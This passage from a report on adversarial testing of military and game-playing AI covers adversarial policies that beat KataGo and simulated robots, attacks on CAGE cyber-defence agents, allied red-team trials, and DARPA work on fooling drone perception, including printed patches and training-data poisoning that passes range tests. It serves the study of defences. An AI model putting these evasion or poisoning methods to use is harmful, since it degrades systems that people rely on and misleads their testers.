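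Gleave and colleagues tried the method on simulated humanoid robots that other researchers had trained by self-play for at least 680 million time steps. The attackers trained for 20 million, less than 3% as many, which took about eight hours on four processor cores. In one game, a runner had to get past a blocker. An ordinary blocker won 47% of the time, while the adversarial blocker won 86% of the time without ever standing up. It collapsed into a contorted position, and the runner fell over without being touched.

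To find out why, Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner. Without this information, the runner did worse against an ordinary blocker but beat the adversarial one 99% of the time. The adversarial blocker had therefore been winning by influencing what the runner observed. Unusual behaviour alone wasn't enough to win, since blockers that moved at random or lay still won less than 1% of games.

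Training the runner against its attacker cut the attacker's win rate from 87% to around 10%, but the retrained runner lost its skill against ordinary blockers. Training it against both kinds reduced this problem, although the ordinary blocker still won 57% of games, up from 48%. Gleave and colleagues then ran the attack again on the retrained runners. The new attackers won at least as often as the old one had, this time by lying on the ground and tripping the runner.

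The method didn't always work. Some humanoid sumo wrestlers did better against their attackers than against ordinary opponents, and attackers did much worse when the wrestlers were simpler, four-legged robots. The humanoids were also less capable than people, so a more skilful system might not have such weaknesses.

### The attack on KataGo

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested that possibility on KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go. KataGo's neural network suggests moves and estimates who is winning, and a search then explores how the game might continue. Researchers measure this search in "visits" per move. At 4,096 visits, KataGo is much stronger than the best human players.

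Wang and colleagues assumed their attacker had more access than a black-box attacker, who sees only a system's inputs and outputs, but less than a white-box attacker, who also knows everything inside it. Their attacker could run KataGo's network on any position and use the outputs to predict KataGo's replies, but it couldn't read the network's internal settings. It started with no knowledge of Go and trained against progressively stronger versions of KataGo. During games, it could only place stones or pass, like any other player.

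The first attacker won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search, after using 0.13% as much computing as KataGo's training. It got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. Wang and colleagues blocked this with a rule that stopped KataGo from passing while the result could still change, and the attacker then lost all of its next 1,000 games. But the rule created a new weakness, and another attacker learned to set up positions in which KataGo needed to pass and couldn't. This attacker lost to the version of KataGo without the rule.

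Repeating the attack on the repaired program also exposed a deeper flaw. The new attacker places a small group of stones that looks doomed. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones form a loop. The attacker then encircles the loop and captures it. Until late in the game, KataGo could escape with moves that even a beginner might find. Yet its estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The Air Force's target recogniser was overconfident in the same way.

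This attacker won all 1,000 games when the original KataGo played without search and 97.3% of 1,000 games when it used 4,096 visits. KataGo's exploitability at 4,096 visits is therefore at least 0.47. More search lowered the attacker's win rate, but it still won 72% of 50 games at ten million visits. At that setting, KataGo needs more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware, far longer than a system flying a dogfight would have.

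Training the attacker took about 2,200 days on a single V100 graphics processor, or 14% of what Wang and colleagues estimate KataGo's training took. An earlier version used 7.6% and already won 94% of games against the repaired program at 4,096 visits. The attacker played about one million games in training, compared with KataGo's 57 million.

Despite all this, the attacker is bad at Go. One of the researchers, a novice, beat it, and it earned only a beginner's rank after more than 2,300 games on a public server. So KataGo beats professionals, professionals beat amateurs, and amateurs beat an attacker that beats KataGo. Game theorists call such a relationship non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. It undermines any attempt to rank systems on a single scale, including the Elo ratings that APL used to match its simulated fighter pilots. Judged by its rank on the server, the attacker would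 have seemed to pose little threat to KataGo.

Other programs had the same weakness. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of 132 games against Leela Zero and 3.5% of 142 against ELF OpenGo, both of which almost never lose to people. A human expert on the team studied the attacker's games and then, playing without a computer's help, won 14 of 15 games against the strongest program available on the server. The expert also won after giving that program a nine-stone head start, normally an overwhelming advantage. Other players have since used the same idea against several top programs. KataGo had been public since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before this attack.

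### Three defences for Go programs

Such a flaw should be easy to fix in Go, because the rules are exact, the attacker has few moves to choose from, and a person can explain the danger to a beginner. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) tested three defences by training new attackers against each.

In December 2022, KataGo's developer began defending against the attack by starting a small share of the program's practice games, initially 0.08%, from positions containing the dangerous loops. By May 2023, the original attacker was losing almost every game against KataGo, even when KataGo used little search. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against the new versions, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, a measure of how much KataGo searches before each move.

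KataGo kept training, but Tseng and colleagues beat its later versions too. One new attacker used a different trick, which they named the gift attack. KataGo gives away two stones in a position where it needs to capture one back, but the rule against repeating an earlier position forbids the recapture. The developer added examples of the latest attacks to KataGo's training, but another loop attack, with a bigger loop, defeated the May 2024 version.

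Tseng and colleagues also ran nine rounds of attack and repair. In each, they trained KataGo until it could handle the latest attacker, then trained the attacker to beat the repaired KataGo. During repair, KataGo played 18% of its games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill. The final version lost only a few per cent of its games to the earlier attackers, but it lost more often to new ones.

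Tseng and colleagues' remaining defence used a different type of neural network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which builds up information about the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer suspected that this made large loops hard to judge. They trained a Go program from scratch with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. The new program reached roughly top human level but had the same weakness.

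These are some of the results from Tseng and colleagues:

| Defence | New attacker | Defender's visits per move | Attacker's wins | Attacker's training, as a share of the defender's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on loop positions (December 2023) | Loop attack | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| Practice on loop positions (December 2023) | Gift attack | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| Practice on loop positions (May 2024) | Larger loop | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
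| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | Separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
| Vision transformer | Retrained original attacker | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The defences did make attacks harder. The separately trained attacker that won 81% of games at 512 visits won only 4% at 4,096, whereas the original attack had quickly carried over to higher levels of search. Training the attack on the vision transformer took more than four times as much computing as training the program itself, partly because that program had so little training.

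Repeated repair also had two drawbacks. Finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as training KataGo to resist them. The repaired program also became weaker at ordinary Go, losing 66% of games to the version it started from. An armed force with a similar result would have to decide whether protection against a specialised enemy was worth losing more often to ordinary ones.

Nearly all the successful attacks were variations on the same loop. People barely notice the differences between them and can defend against each in the same way. KataGo learned to handle the examples it was trained on but did not learn the general idea behind them. If a system beats last year's attack after its developers have trained it on that attack, this is therefore weak evidence that it will survive a slightly different one.

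Retraining can fail more completely when there are several attackers. *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes attacks that work through third parties that aren't the victim's declared opponents. When the researchers retrained the victims against three such agents, the training never converged, and the victims became much worse at their normal task.

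### Training against a pool of opponents

If developers retrain a system against one attacker at a time, it may lose the ability to beat earlier ones. To reduce this risk, they can train each new attacker against the current system, freeze it, add it to a pool with all the previous attackers, and then train the system against opponents drawn from the whole pool. These opponents are trained to find weaknesses, unlike the past versions in APL's pool.

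How developers choose opponents from the pool affects how long training takes. *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a system wastes time on opponents that are much too weak or too strong for it to learn anything. A common remedy, similar to the matching in APL's Coliseum, is to pick the hardest opponents more often.

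In *Learned Controllers for Agile Quadrotors in Pursuit-Evasion Games*, Sánchez Roncero, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained controllers for small drones, with one drone chasing another. Over 13 generations, they trained new pursuers and evaders against frozen opponents from earlier generations. For comparison, they gave other controllers the same amount of training against only the latest opponent. The controllers trained against opponents from many generations did better across the two roles and kept their skill against earlier strategies. Measuring which opponents were hardest added only about 6% to the simulated experience needed for training. The controllers then worked on real 40-gram drones in 42 flights without further training.

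These results show that a pool reduces forgetting. They are weaker evidence about the worst case, because measuring that requires training a new attacker against the finished controller. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports such a test on agents from a two-player game. League training, which uses a pool of varied opponents, generally made the agents harder to exploit than an agent trained alone, but a new attacker still beat the league's best agent about 94% of the time.

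*UC-PSRO* (Jiang, 2026) simulated a swarm of 25 drones attacking against air defences, interceptors and jammers, and trained a dedicated opponent against the finished swarm. Jiang had combined training against a pool of opponents with a method that lets a commander change the swarm's priorities without retraining. The combined system almost never completed its mission, while a version with neither feature succeeded 27% of the time when communications were intact. Tests with the dedicated opponent showed no clear difference in exploitability between a swarm trained against a pool and one trained against a scripted enemy.

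That result is not good evidence against pools. The swarm with adjustable priorities but no pool also failed almost every time, so the pool may not have caused the poor performance. An opponent can't do much more damage to a swarm that already fails its mission, so a low exploitability score is useful only if the system can also do its job. Jiang's simple hand-written controller completed every mission against the scripted enemy, but this doesn't show how it would fare against an opponent trained to stop it.

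Finding attacks takes the most resources, so more efficient searches would allow larger pools. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, which looks for situations in which a group of AI agents plays badly, without training an opponent. A bad response matters only if an enemy can bring the situation about. Training an adversarial policy tests this, because the policy has to reach the situation by playing, but MADRID's search does not.

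### Whether a battlefield enemy could do the same

The KataGo attacker played a million games against its target and queried the target's network throughout. An armed force's own engineers could attack a system this way. An enemy couldn't arrange a million dogfights against another country's aircraft, but it might train on a similar system or obtain a copy.

The Go results give some support to training on a substitute. When the attacker played unfamiliar programs, its win rate dropped from 97% to between 3% and 6%, too low to base a military plan on. But the human expert who understood the trick won 14 games out of 15 against a program the team hadn't built. Human players have also used the trick against FineArt, whose code is not public. The attacker's win rate against other programs therefore greatly understates the danger of a weakness that people can understand. Tseng and colleagues suspect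 the programs share the flaw because they all learned by self-play. Military systems trained in similar ways might share flaws too, even if different companies built them.

*When Actions Disappear* (2026) also found, mostly in small poker games, that attacks that removed some of the victim's available moves carried over from one agent to another. Further training didn't help the victims recover. Such an attack is closer to jamming a drone's controls than to outplaying it, and it assumes an enemy that can choose exactly which actions to block.

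Simulated substitutes for military aircraft are easy to find. Sun and Tan (2026) released *BVR Sim*, a free simulator for long-range air combat that includes models of the F-15, F-16, F/A-18 and F-22. Tan works at China's Air Force Engineering University. An AI pilot trained only on the F-16 won an average of 45.5% of its fights when flying four other aircraft, after adjustments to the flight controllers. But an enemy would also need to imitate the software that flies the real jet, which the simulator doesn't include.

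An enemy that captures a military AI system might be able to use it to search for weaknesses. A drone that comes down in enemy territory can carry a working copy of its model, and the enemy might also get a copy through the kind of cloud breach that Taddeo and colleagues warned about. If the enemy can run the copy, it can query the model as often as it likes. The attackers in Gleave and colleagues' experiments needed only to see how their targets responded. Encryption and tamper protection could stop the enemy from running the copy, but the Go experiments didn't test these defences because KataGo's code and network were already public.

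Regular updates offer some protection against an enemy with an old copy. Wang and colleagues found that different versions of KataGo had different weaknesses, and an attack that worked on one often did much worse on another. In the nine rounds of repair, each new version soon beat the previous attacker more than 95% of the time at 256 visits. But the attackers usually recovered once they could train against the new version. An update therefore helps most if the enemy can't quickly capture the new version too.

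An enemy would also need a good simulator, because a manoeuvre that beats a simulated drone may fail against a real one. Attacks on Go programs avoid this problem because practice and real games have the same rules. Sánchez Roncero and colleagues' flights show that pursuit and evasion learned in simulation can work on real drones, at least tiny ones in a small arena. A friendly tester faces the same problem but can check results on the real system.

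Even without a copy of the system, an enemy learns something from each encounter. Russian troops who repaint their trucks and watch which ones the drones hit are slowly searching for a weakness, with far fewer trials than a computer would use. In the choice between systems A and B, these obstacles lower *p*, the share of battles in which the enemy can use the weakness. Choosing A makes sense only if they keep *p* below about 26% for as long as the system is in service, including after the enemy captures a few.

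## Testing against allied countries' systems and attackers

An armed force's own testers usually have the best access to its AI systems, but they often share the builders' training and assumptions. An ally's testers trained elsewhere, bring different jammers, radios and software, and prepare for different enemies. They may attack a part of the system that the force's own testers have always treated as someone else's job. Outsiders likewise discovered KataGo's weakness by attacking the program.

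Allied testers also have little to lose if the system fails, whereas home testers know that the programme manager may lose funding. But allies have interests of their own. They may hope to sell a competing product, or they may go easy on a host whose help they need.

### The AUKUS vehicle trials

In 2023 Australian scientists attacked British and American robotic vehicles, including the six-wheeled Viking, in a trial called Trusted Operation of Robotic Vehicles in a Contested Environment (TORVICE). The trial was part of AUKUS, the three countries' security partnership, and ran from 4 September to 5 October at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia, as Savage (2024) reported for Janes.

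The vehicles carried no weapons and stood in for autonomous launchers and other uncrewed vehicles on long-range strike missions. According to the Australian Department of Defence (2024), the scientists used electronic warfare, electro-optical lasers, and attacks on positioning and timing systems. The trial tested whether the vehicles could still complete their missions and stay connected to their network.

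The department called the trial a success but did not say how many missions the vehicles attempted or completed, which attacks worked, or whether anyone fixed the weaknesses and tried again. The American account, U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024), also gives no results. It links TORVICE to the first AUKUS trial of AI and autonomy, held in Britain in April 2023, and quotes a Pentagon official, Kimberly Sablon, on the partners' "rigorous red teaming" without saying what this found. In December 2023, AUKUS defence ministers announced that they would bring resilient autonomous AI into national programmes the following year, but without published results, outsiders cannot tell whether the trial supported that decision.

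A count of failed missions would be hard to interpret alone, because jamming satellite navigation also causes trouble for a vehicle with a human driver. To learn about the AI, testers would have to record what the vehicle did after it was jammed, since stopping safely is very different from driving on to the wrong place. For comparison, they would also need runs without interference and, ideally, runs with a person steering under the same attack.

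### The CAGE challenges

Contests in simulation are easier to repeat and score. The Technical Cooperation Program (TTCP), a defence research partnership, has run four CAGE challenges since 2021. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) lists its members as Britain, the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. Their researchers publish a simulated network and scripted attackers, and anyone may submit an AI defender, but the countries don't send their own systems to fight one another.

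Kiely, Bowman and colleagues (2023), in *On Autonomous Agents in a Cyber Defence Environment*, describe the second challenge, in which a defender protects a factory's network. The attacker starts in control of one user's computer and tries to reach the server that keeps the factory running. At each step, the defender picks one of 145 actions, such as inspecting a machine, removing malware, planting a decoy service or restoring a machine to a clean state. Its loss for that step is

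0.1 × user machines captured + servers captured + 1 if it restores a machine + 10 if the attacker disrupts the key server.

The formula leaves out the attacker's starting machine, so a perfect defender scores 0. The organisers used three attackers. "B-line" has information about the network from the start and takes the shortest route to the key server, "Meander" explores and captures each part of the network in turn, and "Sleep" does nothing, so it tests whether a defender overreacts to false alarms.

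Hierarchical defenders did best in most of the trials. A typical one contains several specialists, each trained against one attacker, and a selector that identifies the attacker and activates the matching specialist. The winner of the first challenge had used the same idea. This design suits a contest with a few known attackers, but a real enemy might not resemble any of the attackers used in training.

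The winner scored −54.57, compared with −95.47 for the organisers' own learned defender and −3,112 for doing nothing. An Apple team came second. *Beyond CAGE* (Wolk, Applebaum and colleagues, 2022) describes another defender that members of this team trained, which received no false alarms and knew which attacker it faced. That defender scored −54.73, so the winner probably had little left to gain against these attackers.

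Wolk and colleagues then tested their six trained entries against an attacker the entries had not faced before, a version of Meander that wasted turns attacking machines it already held but could also retake machines it had lost. This version was weaker than the original, since three simple baselines, including one that did nothing, lost less to it. Yet five of the six entries did worse against it, by 11% to 65%. The sixth improved but still had the lowest score of the six. The damage was modest. In the longest games, the second-place entry fell from −19.5 to −26.8, while a baseline that only restored machines scored −175.

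Changing the network did more harm. When Wolk and colleagues swapped the names and operating systems of two servers, the second-place entry's total loss rose from 57 to 172. Decoys work only on certain operating systems, so the ones the entry had learned to plant were probably useless on the altered servers.

Training against stronger attackers may help. The engineering company Frazer-Nash (2024) measured how much more an attacker could gain against a CAGE 2 defender by switching to the most damaging tactics it could find. The figure fell from 39.5 at the start to −12.5 at the end. Frazer-Nash counts the negative result as a win for the defender, but it means only that the search found no better tactics. The true figure can't be below zero, because the best possible attacker could always copy the existing one.

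### Attackers built to beat the CAGE 4 defenders

The fourth challenge, in 2024, was more realistic. TTCP's *CAGE Challenge 4* describes a network supporting a military base that coordinates drone patrols. Five defenders guard different parts of it and can exchange only very short messages. They lose points when simulated staff can't work or reach a service, and can lose up to 10 points for a single incident in a zone with an active mission. The number of machines changes from game to game, which makes it harder to memorise a layout. But the organisers scored every entry against one type of scripted attacker.

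Hand-written rules did well under these conditions. *Automated Cyber Defense with Generalizable Graph-based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) reports that the entry it describes came fifth, the highest place for any entry without such rules.

Masukawa, Bryant and colleagues (2026), in *Trident*, trained a separate attacker against each of four learned CAGE 4 defenders, using a small language model to plan the attacks. For comparison, they also trained attackers by ordinary reinforcement learning. These are the defenders' average scores:

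| Defender | Contest's scripted attacker | Ordinary reinforcement-learning attacker | Language-model attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Graph-based | −202 | −311 | −2,084 |
| H-MARL Expert | −133 | −272 | −850 |
| Another version of H-MARL | −941 | −315 | −2,242 |
| Separately trained agents | −171 | −262 | −1,717 |

The defenders' losses grew by an average of 628% against the language-model attackers, but by only 36% against those trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which did less harm to one defender than the script did. An ally that had tried only the ordinary attackers would have reported that the defenders were fairly robust.

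Much simpler changes to an attacker can also greatly increase a defender's losses. In *What a CAGE 4 Score Measures*, Rice, Park and Kwasinski (2026) adjusted the scripted attacker by hand, without training, so that it moved faster towards causing damage and returned more often to machines it already controlled. The losses of H-MARL Expert and KEEP, a graph-based defender, rose about sixfold. H-MARL Expert scored −843, nearly as bad as its score against the language-model attacker, although the two teams ran separate evaluations.

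Rice and colleagues also found that the scores partly reflect a penalty that the challenge's published reward tables don't list. The simulator deducts one point whenever a defender orders a machine restored, even if the simulator discards the order because the defender is still busy. This penalty made up 41% of KEEP's loss and about four-fifths of the gap between KEEP and H-MARL Expert. Luck also affects the scores. KEEP's average over 100 games has a standard error of about 6.3 points, more than the 4.65 points between first and second place on the leaderboard.

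### AI in NATO and field exercises

NATO countries already hold large exercises in which allied hackers attack allied defenders. Locked Shields, run by the NATO Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence (CCDCOE), brought together more than 4,000 people from 41 nations in April 2026. Sixteen teams defended the systems of a fictional country, including its air defences and power grid, against a red team working from Tallinn. Arvutimaailm's *Algas maailma suurim kübermäng Locked Shields, kus kaalul on riikide ellujäämine* (2026), an Estonian report, said that about 8,000 attacks were expected over two days. It described AI tools that helped attackers find weaknesses and defenders spot unusual activity, though people still led the teams.

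Alias Robotics' *Military-Grade Sovereign AI* (2026) claims that the company's language models ran semi-autonomous defences at Locked Shields under heavy attack. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and even if it is accurate, it describes an AI defending against a largely human red team. AI researchers also take part in the Partners' Run, a related exercise for universities, companies and defence organisations. Dynatrace, a software company, says that one of its staff joined an AI research team there with the CCDCOE, the Swiss defence procurement agency armasuisse and the Netherlands Defence Academy.

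Cyber Coalition, NATO's own annual exercise, made less use of AI. In its 2026 edition, which ended on 4 December, national teams defended virtual versions of their own countries against a red team of NATO hackers. *‘There is real pressure’* (2026), in the Irish Times, reported that one of Ireland's two teams lost control for 10 or 15 minutes and the other never did, and called AI "oddly peripheral" to the exercise. *Nato Cyber Coalition 2026 Tests National Digital Defenses Amid AI Threats* (2026), on the news aggregator Head Topics, reported that Alan Sewell, a lead planner, confirmed that the exercise does not currently use AI.

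One Cyber Coalition scenario came close to testing a weapon. Participants investigated a compromised counter-drone system, and NATO's Cyber Security Centre wrote the malware for the scenario, according to Fakti.bg's *NATO tests its cyber defenses with 1,300 specialists in Estonia* (2026). The scenario tested whether people could diagnose an intrusion and share what they learned, but not how hard the system was to break into, because the organisers had already decided that the attacker got in. The 2025 edition focused on sabotage of critical infrastructure and recovery from attacks on space systems.

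AI was more prominent in African Lion 2026, an American-led field exercise with 30 partner nations, but it was again used as a tool. CBS News' *AI warfare is here* (2026) shows soldiers in Morocco using Maven, a targeting platform from the American company Palantir. An officer said that Maven cut one decision from two or three hours to three minutes, with a human approving the target. An autonomous vehicle called ULTRA drove itself around obstacles while a remote operator controlled its machine gun. CBS News described no opposing AI and no attempt to jam or deceive the systems. The exercise therefore let soldiers judge whether the products were fast and useful, but offered little evidence about how they would perform against an enemy trying to defeat them.

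### Whether allies should disclose fatal weaknesses

When an ally tests a system, it can see the weaknesses its attacks expose, even if no rule requires their disclosure. The Australian scientists at TORVICE saw what their attacks did to British and American vehicles. A country that wants to hide a flaw from an ally therefore has a reason not to invite that ally to test the system.

Taddeo and Floridi wanted policy to require allies to share fatal vulnerabilities. They cited as precedents the European Union's eIDAS regulation on electronic identification and trust services and NATO's agreements with industry. The case for disclosure is strongest when allies run the same system or connect their networks, because an enemy that finds a flaw can then use it against all of them. An ally that doesn't know about the flaw can't repair the system or plan around it.

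There are four main objections:

- **Secrecy.** A description of how to defeat a weapon is usually as sensitive as the weapon's design. Every additional country that holds it gives spies another place to look.
- **Intelligence value.** If the enemy uses the same software, a government may want to leave the flaw unrepaired and exploit it. Telling allies makes it likelier that somebody will fix it.
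- **Commercial ownership.** The supplier may own the model and the test data, and its contract may forbid the customer to share them. It also has a commercial reason to keep failures from other buyers.
- **Fear of looking weak.** A country that admits to a serious flaw may lose export sales and influence within the alliance, and may encourage an enemy to attack.

A government can often avoid the commercial objection by writing disclosure rights into the contract before it buys. The intelligence objection is harder to answer, because a country that finds a flaw and keeps it secret can gain an advantage while its allies bear much of the risk. This objection is weakest when only the allies use the AI system, because no enemy has a copy to exploit.

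Allies can also share less than the full details of a flaw, for example by exchanging attack tools. The CAGE challenges show how this could work. Any of the five countries can download the simulator and attackers, run a secret defender against them at home, and keep the score private. But tools can leak to an enemy. An attack built for one system may also work poorly on another, as the attacker built to beat KataGo did against other Go programs, so a high score against an ally's tools would be only weak reassurance.

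Another option is to share test results without the model. An ally could learn that a vehicle often gets lost when its navigation signals fail, and keep it away from places where jamming is likely, without learning how its software works. For this to help, testers must report which version they attacked, what they attacked it with, and how they scored it. Rice and colleagues checked five published tables comparing CAGE 4 results and found that none gave enough detail to make its numbers comparable. Defence ministries have more reason to leave out such details than the researchers who published those tables.

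Enforcement is the weakest part of the 2018 proposal. Taddeo and Floridi suggested that an outside authority, such as the UN Security Council, should rule on breaches of the disclosure rules, with sanctions for offenders. But the Council could hardly judge whether a NATO country had hidden a fatal flaw without learning of the flaw, and Russia and China are permanent members. A strict duty to disclose might also discourage governments from looking for flaws. A narrower rule seems more practical. A country would have to warn allies that run or depend on the affected system, but could withhold the technical details until a repair is ready.

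### Shared suppliers and shared blind spots

An allied red team is most useful when it notices flaws the home team misses. Suppose three countries' red teams each have a 60% chance of missing a particular flaw. If their misses are independent, all three will miss it about 22% of the time (0.6³). If they use the same tools and make the same assumptions, so that they always miss the same flaws, all three will miss it 60% of the time, the same as one team working alone.

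Allies that use the same suppliers are more likely to share blind spots. NATO is expanding its work with OpenAI, Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and ESET, according to UNN's *NATO held the largest cyber exercise in the Alliance’s history in Estonia* (2026). Amazon's cloud business, AWS, supplied more than 50 accounts for the teams at Locked Shields 2026. Military and industry sources told CBS News that the Maven interface used at African Lion relied on Anthropic's Claude. If an ally's red team used Claude to plan attacks on a product also built on Claude, the plan might leave out the same possibility that the product fails to account for. The two countries might not know they shared a model, because it can sit several layers below the products they bought.

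Buying from different companies does not fully solve this, since separately built systems can share a flaw, as the Go programs did. The four CAGE 4 defenders had different designs, but all did badly once the attacker stopped following the contest's script. One advantage of common suppliers is that a single repair can reach every customer.

Allies can keep some independence by having each red team choose its own tools and write its own attacks before it sees anyone else's. They can also require suppliers to list the models and datasets in their products, and pick testers who don't depend on the same ones. Shared test equipment needs to be checked just as carefully. *CybORG++* (2024) found bugs in the CAGE 2 simulator that probably influenced the defenders' strategies, including one that confused two types of decoy. All the entrants had trained in that simulator, so comparing their scores could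 not have revealed the error.

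## Field attacks on what an autonomous vehicle or drone perceives

DARPA's Squad X programme aimed to warn infantry of anyone approaching them in a city. To train its software to detect people, a squad of US Marines walked around in front of a robot for six days. On the seventh, they played a game in which any Marine who touched the robot undetected would win. The defence analyst Paul Scharre tells the story in his book *Four Battlegrounds*. Task & Purpose's *Marines outwitted an AI security camera by hiding in a cardboard box* quotes Phil Root of DARPA telling Scharre that the software detected none of the eight Marines.

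Five Marines evaded detection by a robot in the middle of a traffic circle, according to Business Insider. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box, giggling, and one walked while holding a stripped fir tree in front. A human sentry would probably have noticed all five, but the software had learned to recognise little besides a walking person.

The Marines used no computers and never looked inside the model, but they had supplied its training data over six days, so they knew what the data covered and could guess what it lacked. An enemy would have to find this out by trial and error. The story also lacks a detection rate for Marines who walked up to the robot without trying to fool it, so we can't tell whether the detector was brittle or barely worked. Scharre told Task & Purpose that the test did not reflect what AI could do by 2023.

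The Marines' game is better evidence about red teams. A program that searches for weaknesses varies only what its author specifies, such as the colours in a picture, and few engineers would think to include somersaults. The Marines needed only a day because they were free to try anything and had a simple goal unrelated to the model.

### Where an opponent can interfere

An autonomous vehicle's sensors record its surroundings. A model identifies what the data shows, such as a person, a rock or clear ground, and planning software then sets the vehicle's route and speed. Beforehand, engineers store and sort recorded sensor data, train the model on it, evaluate the model and load it onto the vehicle.

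Bastian (2025), in *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)*, marked eight points where an opponent could interfere with a drone that identifies targets. Nathaniel Bastian, an Army lieutenant colonel, manages SABER for DARPA, and these were his slides for companies thinking of bidding. The eight points fall into five places:

| Place | What an opponent can do there | When it takes effect |
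|---|---|---|
| Scene | Change what the sensors see, for example with a printed pattern | At once, or later if engineers train on the recordings |
| Sensor | Disturb the sensor itself | At once |
| Data link | Corrupt data on its way from the sensor to storage or to the working model | At once, or after retraining |
| Training data | Enter the database and alter the examples | After retraining |
| Model | Alter the model, or probe it for information about how it works and what it learned from | At once, or in a later attack |

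Attacks that alter the scene are the easiest to attempt because they require no break-in. The others usually require special equipment or access to a computer, and the ordinary intrusion used to gain that access is a separate kind of test.

Attacks on training data can be hard for testers to catch. DARPA's call for bids for *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025) gives the example of an intruder who alters the data used to retrain a vehicle's model. The altered model does badly in one particular environment but still performs well on test ranges. Accurate range results would then mislead testers about how the vehicle will perform where it has to fight. To find the fault, testers would have to check the data itself or try the vehicle in many more environments.

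Fast retraining makes testing harder. DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software for driving off-road without GPS or a prepared map, and reports that engineers can now retrain it for new terrain in a day rather than weeks. An army would want that speed if its enemy kept repainting its trucks. But faster retraining leaves less time to look for poisoned training examples, and each round produces a model that the red team has not attacked.

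A vehicle with several kinds of sensor gives an opponent more to attack, but defeating one sensor may not be enough. Zebra stripes may make a truck harder to identify on camera, but they don't change its shape, which a lidar measures with laser pulses. How much the lidar helps depends on how the software handles conflicting readings. If it always uses the camera's reading, the lidar offers no protection. If it stops the vehicle whenever the readings conflict, an opponent can delay the vehicle just by causing a conflict.

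### GARD's defences

DARPA began by trying to build better defences through a programme called Guaranteeing AI Robustness against Deception (GARD). DARPA (2019) announced the programme and illustrated the problem with an altered stop sign that a person could still read but a self-driving car's software took for a 45 mph speed limit. Existing defences protected against particular attacks that their designers had defined in advance, and GARD aimed to develop a new generation of defences.

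Much of what GARD produced was test equipment. DARPA (2021) described Armory, a virtual testbed where researchers could try their defences against known attacks, then change the scenario to see whether the results held up. Armory drew its attacks from the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library that began outside the programme. The library covers evasion, poisoning, extraction (copying a model's inner workings) and inference (working out what was in its training data). GARD also used a public set of pictures of "adversarial patches", printed patterns that mislead a model when they appear in a scene. According to ExecutiveGov (2021), these pictures showed physical examples, and the programme's manager hoped the tools would help researchers avoid common mistakes that weaken a defence.

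Testing defences against the same known attacks lets researchers compare them, but a defence tuned on Armory could still fail against a new attack, as KataGo's did.

GARD was due to wind down in the 2024 fiscal year. Matt Turek of DARPA told DefenseScoop (2024) that it had built "state-of-the-art defenses" against both digital noise and attacks that someone could carry out physically. DARPA had passed some of the tools to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office. But a year later Bastian told bidders that nobody had practically demonstrated such attacks in operational settings, which would mean that GARD's defences had not been tested against them there either.

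### From the laboratory to the field

DARPA bases its case for SABER on the differences between the laboratory and the field. In the laboratory, researchers control the data, can see inside the model, and tend to attack one picture at a time.

The attacker controls much less outdoors. Light and weather change, and glare can wash out a printed pattern. The vehicle and its target may both be moving, which changes the distance and angle of view. The sensor also processes the image before the model receives it. A pattern still has to work after it is printed, and DARPA suggested that bidders might offer a glare-resistant material that reproduces colours accurately.

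Movement alone can defeat an attack that works well on single pictures. For example, a pattern might hide a truck in 90% of a drone's video frames, and the drone might film the truck for 20 frames. If the software raises an alert after a single detection, and the frames are independent, the pattern hides the truck in all 20 frames only about 12% of the time (0.9^20). If the software waits until it has detected the truck in most of the frames, the same pattern nearly always works. Real frames aren't independent, because neighbouring frames look much alike, so a pattern will tend to work or fail for a whole stretch of video. Testers therefore can't predict the result of a mission from a success rate per picture until they know how the system combines pictures.

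Testers can measure how much less effective an attack is in the real world than in digital tests. They can paste a pattern into recorded video, then print it, put it on a truck, film the truck at the same site and compare the detection rates. They should also film the truck with a plain board of the same size, to check whether the pattern hides the truck better than just covering part of it does.

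DARPA describes earlier research as giving "a large upper bound" on how effective attacks can be. That is reasonable for a laboratory attack used unchanged in the field, but not for field attacks in general. As DARPA's *GARD* notes, research on adversarial AI concentrated on changes too small for a person to notice. An enemy who needs to fool only a machine has no reason to be so discreet, and can use something as conspicuous as a cardboard box. An enemy can also combine methods, such as stealing a copy of the model and then designing a pattern against it. Laboratory results may therefore underestimate the danger as well as exaggerate it.

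### SABER's two exercises

The Department of Defense has an established sequence for testing cybersecurity, which ends with a team attacking the finished system as an enemy would. Bastian told bidders that no equivalent existed for attacks on AI. DARPA's *SABER* says that, as a result, the security risks of AI on the battlefield are "largely unknown". In SIGNAL Media's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming*, Bastian partly blamed an excessive focus on the model, when an enemy could also target the surroundings, the sensors and the data.

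SABER is a 24-month attempt to build a red team that can attack the whole chain. Other government research projects lend it their vehicles and act as the blue team. Companies develop the attack tools, and a government team leads the attacks themselves. They draw on four kinds of method:

- **Physical** methods change the scene, for example with printed patterns.
- **Adversarial AI** methods work out which inputs will mislead a model.
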